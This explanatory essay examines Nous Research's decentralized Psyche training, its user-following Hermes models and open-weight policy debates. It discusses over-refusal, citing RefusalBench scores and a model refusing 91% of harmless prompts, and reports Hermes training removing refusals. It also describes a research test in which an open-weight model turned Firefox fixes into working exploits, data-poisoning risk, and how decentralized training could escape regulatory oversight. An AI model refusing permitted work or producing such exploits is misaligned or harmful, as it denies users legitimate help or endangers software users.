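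A cleaner test would run DisTrO several times in one data center and several times over the internet, with everything else the same. Even then, the results might not hold for pre-training, because post-training makes comparatively small changes to a finished model. The Hermes result shows that Psyche can do this kind of post-training at full speed without obvious damage to the model. Nous published both versions and evaluation results, so others can check the comparison.

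### How far is Psyche from the frontier?

At the speed of the Hermes run, training Consilience on 20 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 years. Finishing in 100 days would require 16 times that speed, or about 385 of the same kind of node if each new one added as much speed as the last. Each new node would probably add less, since every machine in a DisTrO run has to download every other machine's message.

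By the same rule of six operations, the 24 nodes together performed about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center performs about 3 × 10²⁰, or 10,000 times as many. In December 2025, it estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Consilience, if completed, would still have used roughly 100 times less. The computation used for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap with the newest models of late 2026 is probably larger.

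Decentralized training had been growing faster, about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, it would catch up in five and a half years. But the latest record, Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, took only about 1.6 times the computation of Consilience, whose training had stopped seven months earlier.

Epoch doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough hardware to catch up this decade. It estimated from two precedents that today's decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, which would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a data center large enough for a frontier training run.

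Prime Intellect, another company in the field, is more hopeful. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) notes that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and argues that community training could eventually exceed any centralized facility. But the Bitcoin network can safely pay strangers because anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly. Training has no equally quick and reliable check, so Bitcoin's growth is an optimistic guide to how large community training could become.

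Large companies can also spread training across sites, so doing this doesn't by itself give more people control over AI. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen locations thousands of kilometers apart.

### Are half of all data-center GPUs idle?

Quesnelle wants to ease the hardware shortage by using idle GPUs. In the October 2025 TWiT interview, he said that utilization at the largest cloud companies was "only around 50%". Customers often have to reserve GPUs in advance and pay for them whether or not they use them. He said the owner of an idle machine could join a Psyche training run by starting a ready-made software package, at a much lower price than renting GPUs in the usual way.

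He gave no source for the figure, and Epoch says only that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods. Epoch counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in total. If half were idle, they would have about 26 times the capacity of the largest data center, so the claim matters a great deal to the case for Psyche.

"Utilization" could mean the share of GPUs that customers have rented, the share of time the chips are running, or the share of their theoretical speed that a program achieves. Epoch assumes that a frontier training run achieves 30% of theoretical speed, but no one else could use the remaining 70%. Some idle machines are also reserves for busy hours. Quesnelle is probably right that a lot of capacity goes to waste, but the 50% figure is unverified, and the share available to Psyche must be smaller.

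### Who can take part?

In January 2025, Nous promised a network for both data-center chips and gaming cards such as Nvidia's 4090. LambdaClass also gave gaming PCs as an example of machines that could contribute. But Nous screened providers on the test network, and Schwartz reported that only people with access to data centers could take part at first.

The Hermes run also appears to have used large machines. Its speed works out to about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per node. That is more than the theoretical peak of a single H100 in the 16-bit format common in training, so each node must have had several data-center GPUs or the equivalent.

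Nous planned to let anyone join eventually. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues still described Consilience as a run for approved participants only. Nous has not publicly announced an open network since, so Psyche probably still required approval to join in late 2026. Someone had to approve the machines, although Nous has described its runs as having "no human intermediary". That description may be true of the step-by-step coordination.

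Covenant AI's network, Templar, has gone further. It let anyone join the Covenant-72B run, and at least 70 participants contributed in all, with up to 20 in each round. The model has more parameters than Consilience, and its training used more computation but slightly fewer tokens. Participants needed only ordinary internet connections, with 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, and spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing. But each needed about eight B200s, Nvidia data-center GPUs newer than the H100, so people with a gaming PC still couldn't take part.

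The other main networks have taken different routes:

- Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 approved nodes. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 nodes to generate worked solutions for post-training, a job that needs much less communication. It trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.
- Pluralis is the most accessible to people with small machines, because it splits the model among them. In Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, a newcomer identifies themselves with a Hugging Face account and joins while training is under way.
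- Gensyn has worked on verification. Its software makes a model produce identical outputs on different supported hardware and issues a receipt that others can check. This applies to running a finished model, which is easier to reproduce than training, and Gensyn has paused some of its test-network products.

### Crypto money and the turn to business software

Nous wants to pay people for their idle GPUs. Co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz in April 2025 that crypto would let people contribute "less as a donation but more as a transaction". He also argued that crypto would discourage bad actors, because blockchains keep working when some participants are faulty or dishonest. This fault tolerance protects the record of who joined and what they reported, but it can't establish that an update came from honest training. Schwartz said it was unclear whether Nous could fully prevent data poisoning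 while staying as efficient as a single data center.

The crypto investment firm Paradigm supplied nearly all of a $50 million funding round that month. A person familiar with the deal told Schwartz that it valued Nous at $1 billion on a token basis, meaning the value of a cryptocurrency's total supply rather than of company shares. Nous had no token at the time and was still deciding whether to create one or pay contributors in Solana's currency. It mentions neither a Nous token nor payments to contributors in its later posts on Consilience and Hermes 4.3.

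Malhotra acknowledged that many AI researchers distrust crypto and that it leaves "a lot of room for grift". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nous's own researchers had opposed adding a blockchain until the breakthrough in distributed training.

Quesnelle said in the TWiT interview that the roughly $65 million Nous had raised would be a "rounding error" in the budget of xAI's data center. Nous was therefore spending it on software that could use other people's GPUs.

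In its next round, in October 2026, Nous raised $90 million from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund M12, at a reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Dina reported that the money would go into a business version of Hermes Agent, the software assistant Nous released in February. Companies will be able to choose which models it runs, so the product doesn't depend on Psyche or on Nous's own models.

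Nous Research hasn't abandoned Psyche. In August 2026, it still listed Psyche among its products, after Hermes Agent, and its September job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*, presented DisTrO as one of the company's main achievements. But in its list of releases from October, Hermes 4.3 is the only model described as trained on the network.

Nous also still depends on large companies for pre-training. In November 2026, it released Arete-27B, a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (Nous Research, *Introducing Arete-27B*, 2026). Chinese companies now supply the base models, as Meta did when Quesnelle worried about losing access to Llama.

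## Why does Quesnelle want open models that follow their users, and what are the objections?

Nous can build on models from Alibaba and ByteDance because those companies released the weights. But a released model still reflects its developer's decisions about which requests to refuse and which opinions to favor. Quesnelle wants users to make those decisions. He explained why at length in the October 2025 TWiT interview, summing up his reasons as "a free speech argument".

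### Unequal knowledge and the printing press

Quesnelle said that before the printing press, a very small class of people held most recorded information and used it to keep power over everyone else. Printing spread that information and weakened their control. He expects AI to concentrate power in the same way if a few companies decide what it will tell people.

The host, Leo Laporte, suggested that a neutrally aligned model would be the place to learn how to make a Molotov cocktail. Quesnelle answered that Google was already that place, and that Nous adds no new dangerous knowledge. More people probably learned to make firebombs because of printing, too, he said, but he doesn't consider printing a net negative for humanity.

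That answer treats an AI model as a source of facts, like a book or a search engine. A search engine's user still has to find the right pages, judge which are correct and work out why an attempt failed. A capable assistant can do much of that work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users, so the model contributed the skilled work of turning them into attacks, not secret information.

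Researchers ran this test, so it shows what criminals could do with an open-weight model but isn't evidence that they have done it. It is still a clear case in which the argument that "the information is already out there" is not very reassuring.

Quesnelle's point about power also applies here, because if only a few companies and governments have models with such skills, they gain an advantage over everyone else, including software maintainers, who need to find flaws first. So the disagreement is partly about whether to fear many people who could each do limited harm more than a few who could dominate the rest. His argument is strong for political opinions, dark fiction and most medical questions, but much weaker for tasks where a lack of expertise now prevents serious harm.

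### How Nous trains a model to follow its user

"Neutrally aligned really just means aligned to you," Quesnelle told Laporte. The user writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation, and the model adopts the outlook the prompt describes. Quesnelle said a user could ask for the views of a "crazy bleeding heart liberal who lives in Berkeley" or for very different views. Laporte said Elon Musk had tilted his model, Grok, to the right, and Quesnelle agreed that reversing another company's slant doesn't make a model free.

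He also objects to products that compete for attention. He said search engines came to direct people to whatever someone had paid to show them, and AI could do the same. He wants AI to help people do things they couldn't do before. He gives the example of fiction, which he loves but says he writes terribly.

In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) described training data that strongly encourages the model to follow system prompts "exactly and neutrally". They removed refusals from the examples, so the model had fewer to imitate. They argued that language models can do little until people build systems that let them act. They therefore thought that guardrails belong in those systems, and that putting them in the model cuts off lines of thought.

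Quesnelle told TWiT that Nous teaches its models this flexibility through "huge amounts" of role play. Role play made up 6.1% of Hermes 3's training data, or 24 million of 390 million tokens. As a side effect, the largest version could play a confused character with no memory when given an empty system prompt. Nous called this persona "amnesia".

For Hermes 4, Nous used about 19 billion tokens, roughly 50 times as many. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which Quesnelle co-authored, explains how Nous produced much of that variety automatically. A program rewrites a passage from the web in another form, such as turning an encyclopedia article into a rap song. It then writes a task inspired by the result and generates an answer. A different model grades the answers, and the program revises or discards those that fail.

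The report also describes how easily Hermes 4 changes character. When the researchers replaced the label "assistant" before its turn with "me" and added a suitable system prompt, the model often spoke as a peer in the first person. They published example conversations but didn't count how often this happened.

Being willing to play a part is different from following instructions precisely. Results on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as a required length or format, don't support the claim that Hermes follows instructions more exactly than its rivals. The largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5 in reasoning mode, compared with 90.0 for DeepSeek R1 and 91.4 for Alibaba's largest Qwen3. Hermes 3 405B scored 84.9, slightly below the 87.1 for Meta's own version of the same Llama model.

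### Who is the user, and is the model neutral?

The "you" in Quesnelle's definition could mean either the business that runs a chatbot or the customers who use it. The business usually writes the system prompt, and its customers may never see it. A model that follows the prompt faithfully could serve a company that wants to hold its customers' attention, which he opposes. People can avoid this problem by running the model themselves, and Nous Research designed Hermes 4.3 to fit on ordinary graphics cards partly so that they could. But most people use AI through someone else's service.

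No developer can leave every choice to the user, either, so a "neutral" model is best understood as one that is easy to redirect. When a prompt doesn't specify what to do, the model's behavior depends on its training data. Nous used DeepSeek R1 to write some of the example answers for Hermes 4, and built it on models that Meta or Alibaba had already trained.

A model that adopts any role its user assigns will also do so when the user is a fraudster or a propagandist. The Hermes 3 report argues that guardrails belong in the surrounding system. That works for a company offering a public chatbot, which can filter requests and close accounts. But someone who downloads the weights to do harm builds that system themselves and can leave the guardrails out.

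Nous could fairly reply that refusals are weak protection in any open-weight model. Fine-tuning the smallest Hermes 3 took only 147 GPU-hours, and a malicious group could retrain a stricter model with similar compute. This ease of retraining means that Hermes itself adds less harm, but it also strengthens the objection to releasing the weights of very capable models at all.

### What RefusalBench measures

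Nous tests its approach with RefusalBench, a set of 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judges whether each response is a refusal. Answering raises the score except in three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm), where refusing raises it. The table gives some of the scores from the Hermes 4 report.

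| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning | 74.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Hermes 4 405B scored far above the Llama model it was built on, so Nous's training clearly raised the score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has public weights but scored lowest in this table, so a model can be open without being compliant.

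The three exceptions also show that Nous makes moral choices of its own. Its mission statement supports the "unrestricted availability and use" of language models, yet its benchmark rewards models for refusing when the company thinks helping would be wrong. Users didn't choose these exceptions, though most people would agree with them.

A high score means that a model usually attempts requests that others decline. It doesn't show whether the answers were correct, or how much they would help someone cause harm. Nor does it show whether the model follows its user's values. A school might want a model that declines violent requests, and a good test of neutral alignment would check whether the model kept to that rule. Nous nevertheless presented Hermes 4.3's top score as evidence of being "aligned to the user's values". (Nous also built a small model that detects refusals, described in Nous Research's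 *Minos Refusal Classifier*, for its own use.)

An unrelated biology benchmark, also named *RefusalBench*, shows why the refusal rate alone isn't enough. It compares how often a model refuses clearly dangerous prompts with how often it refuses harmless ones. Grok 4.20 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 both refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, but Grok refused only 3% of the harmless ones, while Kimi refused 91%. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost nothing in either group. Quesnelle has good reason to complain about models like Kimi K2.6, but Grok's result suggests developers can fix the problem without giving up refusals.

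### Is open AI safer, as with Linux?

Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who co-hosts the podcast, asked whether guardrails could ever protect people from unforeseen uses. Quesnelle replied that, for now, developers can either work in private and say "trust me bro", or do the research in the open. He compared this to the choice between Microsoft's closed operating system and Linux, whose source code anyone can inspect. He said that Linux has serious flaws too, but that open development is the best way to make an operating system secure.

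The comparison with Linux fails when the danger is misuse. If someone finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it because their own machines are at risk. A model's developer can also publish a safer version, but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and someone who uses a copy to attack others has no reason to replace it.

Weights are also much harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can read a line of Linux and see what it does, but a model is billions of numbers that can't be read that way. The training data would help, but few developers release it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Quesnelle said that Nous publishes the data and methods for Hermes. Those cover Nous's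 post-training, but not the pre-training that Meta, ByteDance or Alibaba did on the underlying models.

Openness helps outside researchers study a model's internal calculations, repeat its developer's tests and keep using the same version for years. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists scientific understanding among the main reasons people support open models, and says it also helps safety in the long term. So open release probably helps people understand how models fail, while making it harder to stop someone from exploiting a failure.

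### His views on extreme risk

Quesnelle limited the Linux argument to the near term. He conceded that in the long term it is "a question" whether people will ever really be able to control AI. But he also said, "I'm not a doomer", and called stories of an AI destroying the universe to make paperclips science fiction. Quesnelle, a practicing Catholic, said Nous was making a tool to help people, not "an alien God to worship".

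He added that he was perhaps a doomer in a different direction. He thinks the danger comes from what people do to themselves with AI. He is most afraid that it will isolate them, put them in echo chambers and leave them less able to understand one another.

TWiT's written summary, labeled as AI-generated and human-reviewed, reports this differently. It says he suggested that the biggest threat was a tiny elite controlling what billions of people see and hear. He did warn about concentrated power and oligarchs elsewhere in the interview, but he didn't rank them as his greatest fear. The summary appears to combine two separate arguments.

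His actual fear is in tension with neutral alignment. A model that adopts whatever outlook its user chooses could become an unusually comfortable echo chamber. Users can ask it to challenge them, and the Hermes 4 report found that an instruction against flattery changed the model's reasoning as well as its tone. But the users who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask.

Quesnelle's concession about control is also in tension with his support for open release. If nobody knows whether people can control future AI, it matters a great deal that they can't take back released weights. His argument about closed doors suggests the reply that the same uncertainty makes it risky to trust a few companies. That risk is a good reason for outside scrutiny, but scrutiny doesn't always require giving everyone the weights.

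### Did California nearly ban open-source AI?

Quesnelle also wants to keep nation-states from controlling AI through a few select companies, according to the episode description for his January 2026 conversation with the investor Raoul Pal, Real Vision's *URGENT* (2026). Some critics saw SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as a direct threat to open models. Pirate Wires' *bug man vs the robots* (2024) said it would "effectively ban open-source AI development" in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed his reasons on a Lawfare podcast.

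The bill's final text didn't ban open-source AI. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and to versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Nous had built on, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and fine-tuning the largest Hermes 4 took an estimated 1.4 × 10²³, so both were below the compute thresholds. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled.

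Even so, the bill could have discouraged larger open releases. It prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version, would cause or enable a catastrophe. A company would find that risk hard to rule out once anyone could retrain the weights. Nous depended on such releases, so the bill could have hurt the company indirectly, but calling the bill a ban was an exaggeration.

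California later passed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its author discussed it with Lawfare in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), in *Scaling Laws*. According to Mozilla, Washington still debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

### Would decentralized training weaken regulation?

Governments can regulate frontier training partly because it is hard to hide, since it needs many thousands of specialized chips, a large building and a lot of electricity. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill defined such a cluster as machines joined by data-center links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. DisTrO is meant to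 make those links unnecessary, so a network of small sites could fall outside the definition regardless of its total capacity.

Part of Quesnelle's case for using a blockchain in Psyche was that it would help resist regulatory control. He told TWiT that "every data center could potentially need a license" one day, and that Nous needed a system with no single point of failure. He also gave technical reasons and cited easier payments.

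For now, the practical effect is small. Hermes 4.3 used 24 nodes, all in data centers, and even Covenant-72B took about 200 times less computation than SB 1047's threshold. A regulator could also count the total computation used to train a model, wherever it took place, and hold the developer responsible. That would work for Psyche while Nous approves the participants. It would be much harder with a large network that anyone could join anonymously, so the objection grows stronger as decentralized training nears its goals.

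### How far behind are open models?

When Quesnelle feared being left without a Llama 4, he also feared that closed models would pull away from open ones. Closed models have stayed ahead, but only by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of several benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

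The lag hasn't grown steadily. On the day their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Some measures show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger closed models that they haven't released. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag gives defenders a little time to prepare before anyone can download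 a model with new attacking skills.

Open models have therefore avoided the collapse Quesnelle feared, but they haven't met his condition for winning, which is to be the best. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Price may matter more than Quesnelle allowed, because many people will accept a slightly weaker model that costs much less. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a common index and cost 60% as much.

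Open models also depend on a few large companies. Quesnelle told TWiT he found it "very troubling and puzzling" that so much open research came from China, and Chinese developers still lead. Some of them attach conditions to their models. Kimi K3's license requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million threshold. American open models rely heavily on Nvidia's money, so a change of leadership there can put their supply in doubt. When chief executive Jensen Huang resigned in November, Lambert (2026) warned in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that the money would probably dry up. Huang returned nine days after that warning.
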